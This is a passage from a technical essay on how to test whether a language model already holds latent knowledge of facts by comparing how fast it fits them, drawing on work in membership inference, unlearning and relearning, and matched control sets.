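Claims from after the training cutoff are sometimes easier to judge than earlier ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly judged 80.5% of claims from after its cutoff and 72.6% of earlier ones. The paper mentions that newer data may have reached OpenAI's models. However, Llama 3.1 8B also did better on the later claims, with 68.6% against 63.3%, so those claims may have been easier to judge.

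Training on recent text can also make later events easier to guess. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued the pretraining of six open models on web pages collected after their cutoffs, then tested them on true/false and multiple-choice questions about the news. On events after the cutoff, scores rose by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose by 0.028, about two thirds as much, on questions from pages the models could not have read because they were published after the last training data were collected. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it would be a mistake to credit the whole gain to facts learned from the new pages.

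The main test questions came from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from news reports. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts in its true/false questions to answer over 80% of them correctly.

### Drift between old and new text

Research on membership inference provides the best evidence that old and new sets differ in topic and vocabulary. Membership inference tries to determine whether a model trained on a particular text. Researchers test a method on members (texts the model trained on) and non-members. Many researchers took members from before the cutoff and non-members from after it, so a method could succeed just by recognising recent text.

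Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate such sets without using a language model. Their classifiers used dates or the words and short phrases in each text. They trained the bag-of-words version, which ignores word order, on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. Some results below are given as AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

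| Test set | Measure | Without a language model | Best published attack on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events before 2017 and after 2022) | Members found at 5% false alarms | 94.7% | 43.2% |
| BookMIA (older books and books from 2023 on) | AUC | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.799 | 0.796 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.753 | 0.745 |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.7% | 2.5% |

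On WikiMIA, the latest date mentioned in each text was enough on its own to identify 52.3% of the members. In the last row, where the gap is one month, drift is much weaker but still present. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a file label from a conference with a deadline that month.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured how drift grows with time, using a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model whose training data included arXiv papers up to July 2020. The best of the five attacks in the main comparison had an AUC of 0.555 when members and non-members came from the same collection. The AUC was 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 and 0.795 with non-members from June 2023.

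Most of the increase was already present one month after the cutoff. But the members came from many earlier years and the non-members from a single month, so the two sets were typically more than a month apart. The researchers had also collected the newer papers in a slightly different way. Choosing new facts from just after the cutoff is not enough to make the two sets comparable if the old facts span many years.

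The rise after August 2020 is harder to explain by shared phrasing, because the share of seven-word sequences that also occurred in the training data fell only from 22.7% to 20.5%. Duan and colleagues suspect two other causes: changes in topic, such as the growth of research on language models, and dates, references and terms that reveal when a text was written.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark that selects members to match the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in text quality and date. A bag-of-words classifier then scored within 0.02 of 0.5 in all nine domains, and the best attacks on the models averaged only 0.68.

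They also built a version without the matching, which affected different attacks in different ways. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the AUC of an attack based on perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) by 0.29. It lowered the AUC by 0.31 for another attack, which adjusts for how well the text compresses. Drift can therefore create a difference or hide one, and researchers can't correct for it by assuming that new text is always harder.

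Shi and colleagues could match dates because their non-members came from the same period as the members and had stayed out of training for reasons other than date, but post-cutoff facts can never have the same dates as the facts a model already knows. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the right comparison is with how the model would treat the same text if it had not trained on it, and that later texts are a poor substitute. One of their alternatives is to insert randomly chosen strings into the training data, which is close to using invented facts.

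These studies used passages that were often hundreds of words long. A short question gives a classifier less text to use, so drift may be smaller. But drift affects the model's loss on a text, and a higher starting loss can slow fitting.

### Drawing both sets from one series

Researchers can keep old and new facts similar by using yearly contests. For example, they could take 300 tournaments, awards and races and ask "Who won the [year] [contest]?" once for a year before the training cutoff and once for a year after the model's release. Both sets of questions would cover the same contests, with the same template and kind of answer.

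A fact should be dated by when the event happened, which may be earlier than when it appears in a web crawl or database. In the web data that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30–40% of the addresses were new to the crawl, and the rest were pages it had visited before. In *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of Wikidata and warn that a fact missing from the older copy may still predate it. They counted an entity as new only if it was missing from the older copy and had a creation date later than that copy.

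The two sets still differ in the year each question mentions. Testing several old years would show whether the year affects how fast the model fits the answers. Suppose a model takes an average of 3.0 epochs to fit winners from 2019, 3.2 for 2020, 3.4 for 2021 and 3.6 for 2022. Continuing the trend gives 4.2 epochs for 2025. If the 2025 winners actually take 9, the 4.8 epochs above the trend are much better evidence of prior knowledge than the full gap between old and new winners. The trend may also partly reflect prior knowledge, since less text about recent winners existed when developers collected the training data.

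### Checking the sets without a language model

The next step is to train a bag-of-words classifier to tell old questions from new ones, using both the questions and the answers. The answers matter because a new generation of winners may have different names. The researcher should hide the years because they would make the task trivial.

Two questions about the same contest must both go in the classifier's training data or both in its test data. Otherwise the classifier could learn that a contest's name means "old" and then misclassify the new question about that contest. This would lower the AUC and could hide real drift. Das and colleagues found a related problem in BookMIA, where the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test data.

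An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test is large enough. For a classifier that is guessing, with $m$ old and $n$ new test questions, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

The standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.04 with 100 questions of each kind, so an AUC of 0.57 could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, it is 0.013. If the classifier can tell the sets apart, choosing another series is better than deleting the words that distinguish them. Das and colleagues call such repairs brittle, and a classifier's failure rules out only the cues it could use.

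### Measuring guessability

A model with an earlier cutoff can show how guessable both sets are, if it was trained on neither. The time between its cutoff and the facts matters, because last year's champion is a better guess for this year's than the champion from six years ago. If the model under study has a cutoff at the end of 2023 and the new facts are from 2025, the equivalent model for guessing old facts from 2021 is one with a cutoff at the end of 2019.

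*DatedGPT* (2026) makes it practical to compare how easy two sets of questions are to guess. It provides twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The 2019 model could be tested on questions about 2021, and the 2023 model on questions about 2025. If they do equally well, the two sets are probably about equally easy to guess.

Larger models may guess better, so small ones can't provide an exact correction. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of date-restricted text. These models approach Gemma 3 4B in language comprehension and common-sense reasoning. Researchers who need instruction-tuned models could use those in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), one of which was trained only on text up to 1999.

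Telling a current model to pretend it is 2019 is a poor alternative. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such prompts suppress knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases.

The old and new facts must also go through equivalent filters. Wu and colleagues removed news questions that GPT-4o could already answer, which sensibly excludes leaks and lucky guesses but leaves a harder set of new facts. If the old facts are not filtered in the same way, they will look faster to fit partly because they still include the easy questions. Removing the 2021 winners that the 2019 model can guess, and the 2025 winners that the 2023 model can guess, would treat both sets alike.

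### New facts and updated facts

The winner of the 2025 edition of a contest is a new fact that leaves the 2024 result true. But a changed answer to "Who is the reigning champion?" is an update that contradicts what the model learned before, so training on updates raises the same problem as training on shuffled answers.

Of the 327,688 changes in *WikiFactDiff* between January 2021 and February 2023, only 32,875 were updates that replaced one value with another. Another 155,105 added a new kind of fact about an existing entity, such as a date of death, and 132,857 concerned new entities.

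To identify updates, *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) keeps a pair of statements only if the model judges the old one true and the new one false. The wording of such a check matters. *ViAdminShift*, which covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, found that most models that knew about the reform still gave the old answer to a plain question, but gave the new one when the question named the reform. A researcher who asked only the plain question would mistake a known update for an unknown one.

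*FineTuneBench* provides a comparison of new and updated facts. Wu and colleagues trained three OpenAI models and two Gemini models on four kinds of question. They report that the models correctly answered an average of 37% of test questions about new facts, such as reworded versions of the training questions, and 19% of those about updates. Each average combines real and invented facts, and separating them gives a clearer picture:

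| Training facts | Kind | Training questions right (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o) | Test questions right (average of five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | New, real | 100%, 100%, 100% | 44% |
| Fictional people | New, invented | 100%, 99%, 91% | 29% |
| Medical guidelines | Updated, real | 96%, 60%, 72% | 32% |
| Renamed code functions | Updated, invented | 100%, 100%, 94% | 6% |

With only real facts, the difference shrinks from 18 percentage points to 12. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the news test used reworded questions while the medical test used patient descriptions.

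The third column is closer to a measure of fitting speed. The OpenAI models memorised all the news but not all the medical guidelines, which suggests that updates are harder to fit than new facts. However, Wu and colleagues trained for up to 30 epochs on new facts and only 20 on updates. The models also fitted nearly all the renamed functions, even though the new names contradicted ones they had previously given correctly. Conflict with an old answer is therefore not enough to explain the slower fit on medicine.

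The Gemini models got at most 6% of the training questions about new facts right. When asked about the fictional people, they mostly kept replying that no such person was known. This looks like the refusal problem again, and a researcher who saw only the learning curves could mistake it for extreme difficulty with new facts.

The training method can matter just as much. *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained a language model on 128 Japanese entertainment articles from after its cutoff. Before training, the model answered 2% of the questions about them correctly. Training on question-answer pairs alone raised accuracy on a sample of the training questions to 6% after one round and 22% after five. A method that added 200 paraphrases of each article and a stage of preference training reached 82%. This is another reason not to compare fitting speeds between studies. Neither of these two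 studies compared the new facts with facts the models already knew.

### Expiry

A set of post-cutoff facts works only for models that predate those facts. The news in *FineTuneBench* is from September 2024 and was new to all five models. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, averaged 1.67 out of 2 on Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events up to late 2024, so it probably knows much of that news. Researchers have to check each set against each model's release date and replace the set as new models appear. Replacing it takes fairly little work if the facts come from a yearly series, because every season supplies new answers to the same questions.

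## Different models trained on the same examples

A single model either knows a fact or doesn't, so its known and unknown examples are always different questions. Researchers can compare known and unknown examples of the same question by using two models, only one of which knows the answer. Training both on identical examples keeps answer length, template and answer frequency the same, and anything that makes an example equally easy for both models cancels out. The model that lacks the knowledge is the reference model.

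Comparing two models on one set of facts isn't enough to show that the faster one already knew them. If the first model fits the facts in 3 epochs and the second takes 12, the second may just be a slower learner. Researchers can check this by training both models on another set of facts that only the second model already knows.

### A crossed comparison

Suppose model A knows the facts in set S, model B knows those in set T, and both models train on both sets. These made-up figures are average epochs to a first correct answer:

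| | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (knows S) | 3 | 9 |
| Model B (knows T) | 12 | 5 |

Let $m$ be a model's general slowness, $s$ the difficulty of a set, and $k$ the number of epochs that a model saves by knowing a set. The four times are then

$$t_{AS} = m_A + s_S - k_S, \qquad t_{AT} = m_A + s_T$$

$$t_{BS} = m_B + s_S, \qquad t_{BT} = m_B + s_T - k_T$$

Subtracting one set from the other within each model removes $m_A$ and $m_B$. Both results still contain $s_S - s_T$, which disappears when we subtract one result from the other:

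$$(t_{AS} - t_{AT}) - (t_{BS} - t_{BT}) = -(k_S + k_T)$$

With the numbers in the table, this is $(3 - 9) - (12 - 5) = -13$. Prior knowledge shortens training by a total of 13 epochs across the two sets, or an average of 6.5 per set.

The 6.5 is only the average of the epochs that knowledge saved on S and on T. The same four times would result if knowledge saved 3 epochs on S and 10 on T, and B were generally 6 epochs slower than A. A third set that neither model knows, such as invented facts, would show how much slower B generally is. If A fits that set in 10 epochs and B in 12, B is generally 2 epochs slower. Without prior knowledge, A would then have needed 10 epochs for S and B would have needed 11 for T, so the savings are 7 and 6 epochs.

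### Differences and ratios

The calculation assumes that a slow model takes a fixed number of extra epochs on every set. It might instead take a fixed multiple of the time. On a ratio scale, the result is

$$\frac{3/9}{12/5} = \frac{1}{7.2}$$

Knowledge then makes fitting 7.2 times faster across the two sets, or about 2.7 times faster per set (the square root of 7.2).

The wrong scale can create an effect where none exists. Neither model knows any of the facts in these two cases:

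| | A on S | A on T | B on S | B on T | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes twice as long | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| B takes 3 epochs longer | 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the first case, the difference of 6 epochs wrongly suggests that A has prior knowledge of T or B has prior knowledge of S. In the second, the ratio of 0.67 wrongly suggests that A has prior knowledge of S or B has prior knowledge of T.

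The fixed-kernel formula gives some support to both scales. The time an error takes to shrink to a given size is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so knowledge that doubles the eigenvalue halves the time. Knowledge that halves the starting error instead subtracts a constant amount of time, but that constant is smaller in a model that learns faster. Calculating the result on both scales is therefore sensible.

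The direction of the effect in the crossed example doesn't depend on the choice of time scale. Model A fits S before T, and model B fits T before S. Stretching or compressing the time scale can't change either order. If both models had fitted S first, by different amounts, a change of scale might have removed the effect.

### Differences that don't cancel

The same answer can differ in length between two models unless they share a tokenizer, because one tokenizer might split "Hubbard County" into two tokens and another into four. The same learning rate can also be low for one model and high for the other. This matters little if it speeds up or slows down every example by the same factor, because the ratio scale removes that factor.

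Skill at using cues is a harder problem. Suppose A's pretraining text was mostly Finnish and B's mostly Peruvian, and the two sets ask which towns obscure Finns and Peruvians come from. Each model can use the surnames of one region to narrow down the answers. A would fit the Finnish set first and B the Peruvian set, even if none of these people appeared in either model's pretraining text. The crossed pattern would be real, but it would come from knowledge of surnames.

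Shuffling answers among people whose surnames suggest the same region would measure this advantage, because any crossed pattern that remains can't come from stored facts about individuals.

The choice of sets can also bias the result. If S contains every question that A answers correctly and B doesn't, some of A's correct answers will be lucky guesses. Choosing questions this way also can't identify latent knowledge, which by definition doesn't appear in A's answers, so researchers have to rely on what they know about each model's training instead.

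### Choosing a reference model

| Reference model | Main advantage | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Certain to have no prior knowledge | Command of language, familiarity with names, skill at using cues |
| Smaller model | Often the same tokenizer and training text | Capacity; it may know many of the same facts |
| Earlier checkpoint | Same architecture and tokenizer | Amount of training; it may already have met the fact |
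| Earlier cutoff | Lacks facts about later events | Familiarity with recent names and topics, often capacity and tokenizer too |
| Twin trained without the facts | Nearly everything else is the same | Anything else the omitted text taught, chance differences between runs |

**Random weights** have been a control in research on factual recall since 2021. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used the LAMA benchmark, which asks models to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "Dante was born in ...". They trained BERT, an early language model, on up to 1,000 facts for each relation and tested it on other facts. The pretrained model got 51.9% right. The same network with random weights got 19.8%, even though it could have learned only from the training facts. Three other models gave similar results, with 19.6% to 21.4% for random weights.

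Guessing the most common answer explains much of this, but some relations also contain strong cues. The random-weight network named the right manufacturer for 70.2% of products, while always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for only 8.8%. Many of the product names, such as "BMW E9", include the manufacturer's name.

The random-weight control probably underestimates surface ease. On a slightly different version of the test, a simple classifier that counts which words go with which answers scored 24.6%, better than the random-weight network. AutoPrompt, a method that searches for effective prompts, got nothing right with random weights. With the pretrained model, it found prompts that produced the most common answer over 95% of the time for six relations. The pretrained model was better at exploiting answer frequency, so subtracting the random model's score would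 have counted some of that skill as knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues therefore combined several controls. They classed a test fact as easy if the word-counting classifier or a partly or wholly randomised BERT could predict it, and as hard otherwise. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. Their own prompting method correctly predicted 75.6% of the easy facts and 33.0% of the hard ones. They caution that some hard facts may still be predictable from the training data.

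Random weights are an even weaker reference for fitting speed, because the network has to learn to process the question before it can associate a name with an answer. Pretraining helped even with arbitrary tags in *Probing via Prompting*, so a pretrained model should fit faster than a randomly initialized one on facts that were absent from its pretraining data.

Smaller models share some of the larger model's knowledge, particularly of famous facts, so subtracting their fitting times removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Smaller models may also memorise everything more slowly.

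**Earlier checkpoints** work well for measuring what a model learned in its latest stage of training. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tried to identify the examples used to fine-tune a model and found that the model's own pretrained version was generally the best reference, ahead of models trained specifically as references. For facts learned in pretraining, though, researchers need a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the fact, and that checkpoint will also have had less training on everything else.

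**Models with earlier cutoffs** can be compared with later ones on two sets of facts, and the yearly DatedGPT models allow this with a single architecture. Suppose the 2023 model fits facts from 2018 in 3 epochs and facts from 2021 in 4, while the 2019 model takes 3.5 and 10. Then $(4 - 3) - (10 - 3.5) = -5.5$, so training on text from 2020 to 2023 saves about 5.5 epochs on the 2021 facts relative to the 2018 facts. Some of that saving may come from familiarity with people who became famous after 2019.

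### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Membership inference also has to separate prior exposure from ease. A model may give a text a low loss because it trained on the text or because the text is easy to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to compare the target model with a reference model. A text that is likely under both is merely easy, while one that is likely only under the target suggests memorisation.

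Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this by subtraction. They gave each example a score $s$, such as its negative loss, and subtracted the average score from reference models $g$ trained on other data from the same distribution:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = s(\text{target}) - \text{average}_g\, s(g)$$

With one reference model, the AUC changed as follows:

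| Dataset | Loss alone | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 0.542 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 |

Subtraction helped on most datasets. But when Watson and colleagues used the model's confidence as the score instead of its loss, subtraction lowered the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.852 to 0.707.

They also counted how often the two models disagreed by chance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the target was right and the reference wrong on about 8–12% of images that neither had trained on, so none of these disagreements came from prior exposure. The same must happen with individual facts, so a single pair of models can't show that one of them knows a particular fact. Using ten reference models instead of one raised the AUC by up to 0.05. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference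 attacks on large language models* (2025), some attacks use tens or hundreds of reference models and others only one or two, but training even one large language model for this purpose often costs too much.

Later papers criticise the subtraction itself. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that it greatly raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high losses, making them look like members. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) adds that easy members and hard non-members can end up with similar scores. Fitting times have the same problem:

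| | Target model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fact, known to the target | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 1 epoch |
| Hard fact, unknown to both | 20 epochs | 24 epochs | 4 epochs |

The unknown fact has the larger difference. The easy fact can't have a large one because even the reference model fits it almost at once. The second paper addresses this by training a classifier on both the original and the subtracted scores. For fitting speed, researchers could compare facts that the reference model takes about equally long to fit.

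Subtraction has been disappointing for pretrained language models. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, it was the best attack overall, but no attack reached an AUC above 0.6 except on code from GitHub. Most of the reference models they tried performed poorly, and combining them all didn't help. They recommend a reference trained on similar but largely separate data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) trained such references on different parts of the same corpus. For facts, separate documents aren't enough, because two collections of web pages with no page in common can still both mention where a singer was born.

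### Relearning after unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, called the forget set. The ideal result is the model developers would get by retraining without those data, so a retrained model is the natural reference. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) lists relearning time, the number of epochs a model needs to learn the forget set, as one measure for comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. If the unlearned model needs fewer epochs, some of the old knowledge probably remains.

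Studies of large language models often omit this reference. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe retraining as prohibitively expensive and compare recovery with the original model instead. One unlearning method lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning once on the whole forget set brought it back to about 77%. But a model that had never been trained on those texts might have reached a similar accuracy after the same fine-tuning, since the test used the same material.

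Recovery after training on unrelated text is better evidence, because such text can't teach the forgotten material. Xu and colleagues found that recovery this way was slower. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that texts with similar syntax revived more of the forgotten material than texts on the same topic did.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, did compare unlearned models with retrained ones, using image generators. The models had to forget the digit 1 in MNIST or male faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers then trained each model for 50 steps on 20 images from the forgotten class and checked how many of 128 generated images belonged to it. They report each increase as a ratio to the retrained model's increase. The ratios imply these counts:

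| | Increase in retrained model | Increase in unlearned models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six methods | 111 images | 0–35 images | 0–0.32 |
| CelebA, four methods | 70 images | 93–107 images | 1.33–1.53 |

On CelebA, all the unlearned models recovered faster than the retrained one, which suggests that they still held information about male faces. On MNIST, they all recovered more slowly. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance differences in training could have affected the results, although the MNIST gap is very large.

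An unlearned model that had lost exactly what the retrained model never had should recover at the same speed as the retrained model, with a ratio near 1. The MNIST ratio of 0.3, which Mandal and Gottwald interpret as a sign of successful unlearning, means that something else slowed the unlearned models down. The same factor could also have hidden surviving knowledge.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a likely explanation. In its experiment, a network was trained on sequences generated by rules at several levels, then fine-tuned until it stopped using some of them. A network with random weights learned the lowest-level rules among these in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo their suppression. Longer fine-tuning also made relearning slower. This slowdown began while a probe could still read the relevant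 information from the network almost perfectly, so lost information can't be the only cause. A slow fit is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Optimiser settings can complicate the comparison further. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measured relearning by adding up the excess error over $K$ steps:

$$\text{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left( \Phi_t - \Phi^* \right)$$

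Here $\Phi_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps and $\Phi^*$ is the error after full training. A higher total means slower relearning. Like accumulated loss, the measure depends partly on the model's starting error. An unlearning method that deliberately raises the loss on the forget set can therefore score well even if the model retains the information.

Tran and Woo found that adding noise to the weights during unlearning generally delayed relearning in image classifiers trained by gradient descent. The ranking of methods stayed largely the same when they reduced the step size a hundredfold, although the smallest steps made some methods hard to tell apart. In an image generator trained with Adam, however, noise combined with gradient ascent on the forget set made relearning faster, lowering the total from 530 to 507 with one base method and from 538 to 517 with another. They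 suspect that Adam caused the difference, but the model and task also differed. Researchers who compare two models should at least use the same optimiser for both and try several learning rates.

### Twins with known training histories

The clearest evidence that hidden knowledge can speed up training comes from comparing two models that behave alike but were trained on different data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. To check the imitation itself, they also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the same outputs.

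All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. This happened at every learning rate. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. The models had nearly the same outputs at the start and trained on the same text, so neither a lower starting loss nor the text itself can explain the advantage.

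In the Korean experiment, the bilingual model had trained on 2 billion tokens and the English-only model on 1 billion, so some of the bilingual model's advantage could come from more training in general. The arithmetic experiment avoids this imbalance because Lee and colleagues replaced the missing problems with more English text and trained both models for 1,000 steps.

They also mixed different amounts of noise into the weights of unlearned models, then retrained the models to restore their other abilities. The more of the old weights they replaced with noise, the more slowly the models relearned, as would be expected if the speed came from something stored in those weights. But a language and a method of multiplication are broad abilities with many shared parts, and an isolated fact such as a person's birthplace may leave a much weaker trace.

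A twin may also learn faster because it has features that help with the lost material but are not part of that material. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them to French. The models' accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as their 25.4% on scrambled audio. When switched back to German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only heard French.

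A third group had learned English before French. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than this group, so little of their advantage comes from simply having learned another language first. Together the two figures imply that the English-first models were less than 2% faster than the French-only ones.

The surviving traces of German were mostly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Swapping those layers with those of a French-only model removed more of the advantage than swapping later ones. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the models kept these low-level traces but lost most of what they had built on them. Similarly, a language model could fit a lost fact faster because a name in it is familiar.

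Twins of the largest models are too expensive to train, but checkpoints of open models can approximate them. Pythia was trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and Duan and colleagues tested the model at successive checkpoints in a single pass through it. If the order of the texts is known, researchers can look for facts that first appear between two checkpoints and fine-tune both checkpoints on them. Fine-tuning both on a second set of facts, which first appear after the later checkpoint, would show how much the model had improved at learning in general.

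Suppose the earlier checkpoint takes 11 epochs to fit each set, while the later checkpoint takes 4 for the first and 9 for the second. The later checkpoint is 7 epochs faster on the first set, but 2 of those reflect general improvement, since it is also 2 epochs faster on the second set. The other 5 reflect exposure to the facts. If the order of the texts was random, the two sets should also be about equally difficult. However, weak membership inference results on Pythia suggest that a text seen only once leaves little trace.

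Researchers can create stronger traces by continuing the pretraining of two copies of one model. They would invent 2,000 people, divide them at random into sets S and T, and give both copies text about everyone. Only the first copy's text would state the birthplaces of the people in S, and only the second copy's text would state the birthplaces of the people in T. Both copies would then train on all 2,000 birthplace questions. In this version of the crossed comparison, the copies have the same tokenizer and capacity, and the names are equally familiar to both. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the cues in one set favour one copy.

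## Matching on length, answer frequency, template and starting loss

Random assignment is possible only when researchers control what a model trains on. Researchers studying real facts in a finished model can't choose which ones it already knows, and the known and unknown facts will usually differ in answer length, answer frequency, template and starting loss. They can match each known fact with an unknown one that is similar in all four respects, then compare fitting speeds within the pairs. Alternatively, they can use regression adjustment, which keeps every fact and estimates how much each variable contributes to speed.

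### Answer length

Under exact-match scoring, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets 90% of one-token answers right but only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of five-token answers.

Counting an answer as right only when every token is right makes long answers look slow to fit. Suppose accuracy per token starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points per epoch for both short and long answers. The model gets half of the one-token answers right after 5 epochs. To get half of the five-token answers right, it needs a per-token accuracy of $0.5^{1/5}$, or 87%, which takes almost 9 epochs.

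Later tokens of an answer are sometimes easy to predict, as in "Hubbard County", so it may be better to count only the tokens that have a substantial starting loss given the earlier part of the answer. The match on length should also be closest for short answers, because in the example above a second token adds about two epochs, while an eighth adds only a tenth of an epoch. A regression that is linear in length would miss this difference.

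Researchers can check a match with the standardised difference, which *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) defines as the gap between the group means after matching, divided by the standard deviation within the groups before matching. Suppose answers average 2.1 tokens for known facts and 2.9 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the groups start half a standard deviation apart. If matching brings the averages to 2.4 and 2.5, the standardised difference is 0.06.

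### Answer frequency

A model can reach a low loss on common answers without knowing any facts, as in the group whose answer frequencies alone brought the loss down to 1.75 bits. How much frequency affects speed depends partly on the optimiser. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and tracked the loss on common and rare words separately. The model made little or no progress on the rarest words with stochastic gradient descent, but made progress on all of them with Adam.

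They explain the difference with a simplified model in which each answer has its own parameter. Gradient descent on the average loss multiplies the remaining error for an answer with frequency $\pi$ by $1 - \alpha\pi$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 1$, an answer that makes up 40% of the labels loses 90% of its error in 5 steps, while one that makes up 0.4% needs 575 steps. Adam behaves more like a method that takes equal steps for every parameter regardless of gradient size, so frequency matters much less.

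Language models are usually fine-tuned with Adam or one of its variants, so common answers probably have a smaller advantage than they would under plain gradient descent. The advantage may also depend on how similar the questions are. Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast when the inputs have almost nothing in common. That result may not apply to questions that share a template, since they have a lot in common.

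The closest match pairs two facts with the same answer, such as the birthplaces of a known and an unknown musician who were both born in London. This equalises answer length and frequency. However, it excludes every answer that occurs only once, which leaves the more common answers, the ones a model is most likely to guess. Matching within frequency bands (once, two to five times, and so on) keeps more of the rare answers.

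Researchers should match examples after training or, if they drop unmatched examples first, recount how often each answer occurs before training. Dropping examples changes these frequencies, so two answers that were equally common in the full training set may not be equally common in the reduced set.

### Template

Known facts tend to cluster in certain templates, so Gekhman and colleagues balanced the relations in their training sets. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* illustrates how strongly shared wording can affect which facts a model produces.

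The experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a Llama 2 model trained on the full set and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tested whether further training on other questions would bring back the ten authors' full names. One set of questions covered the same authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details. The other was about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

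They measured how similar two questions $s_1$ and $s_2$ were in form by counting the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for same-form questions about other authors and 0.23 for different questions about the forgotten authors. The same-form questions restored the forgotten names more effectively with all three unlearning methods. With one method, after 50 steps of unlearning, the same-form questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none.

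Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is ...") and affected the names less. Training on the same phrasing with other names undid this suppression, and the model produced the forgotten names again. The gradients of the same-form questions were also closer in direction to those of the test questions. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that relearning first reverses changes along directions that many examples share.

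The forgotten names did not appear in the same-form questions, so the model must have kept some information about them, which the shared template helped bring out. Besides producing false positives, a shared template could therefore cause two equally well-stored facts to be fitted at different speeds, if 1,000 training examples use one fact's template and only ten use the other's.

For datasets built from fixed templates, researchers can control for template by comparing known and unknown facts within each template and averaging the differences, so that each template has the same weight in both groups. For freely worded questions, they could match on edit similarity, although long names lower the score even when the questions have the same form.

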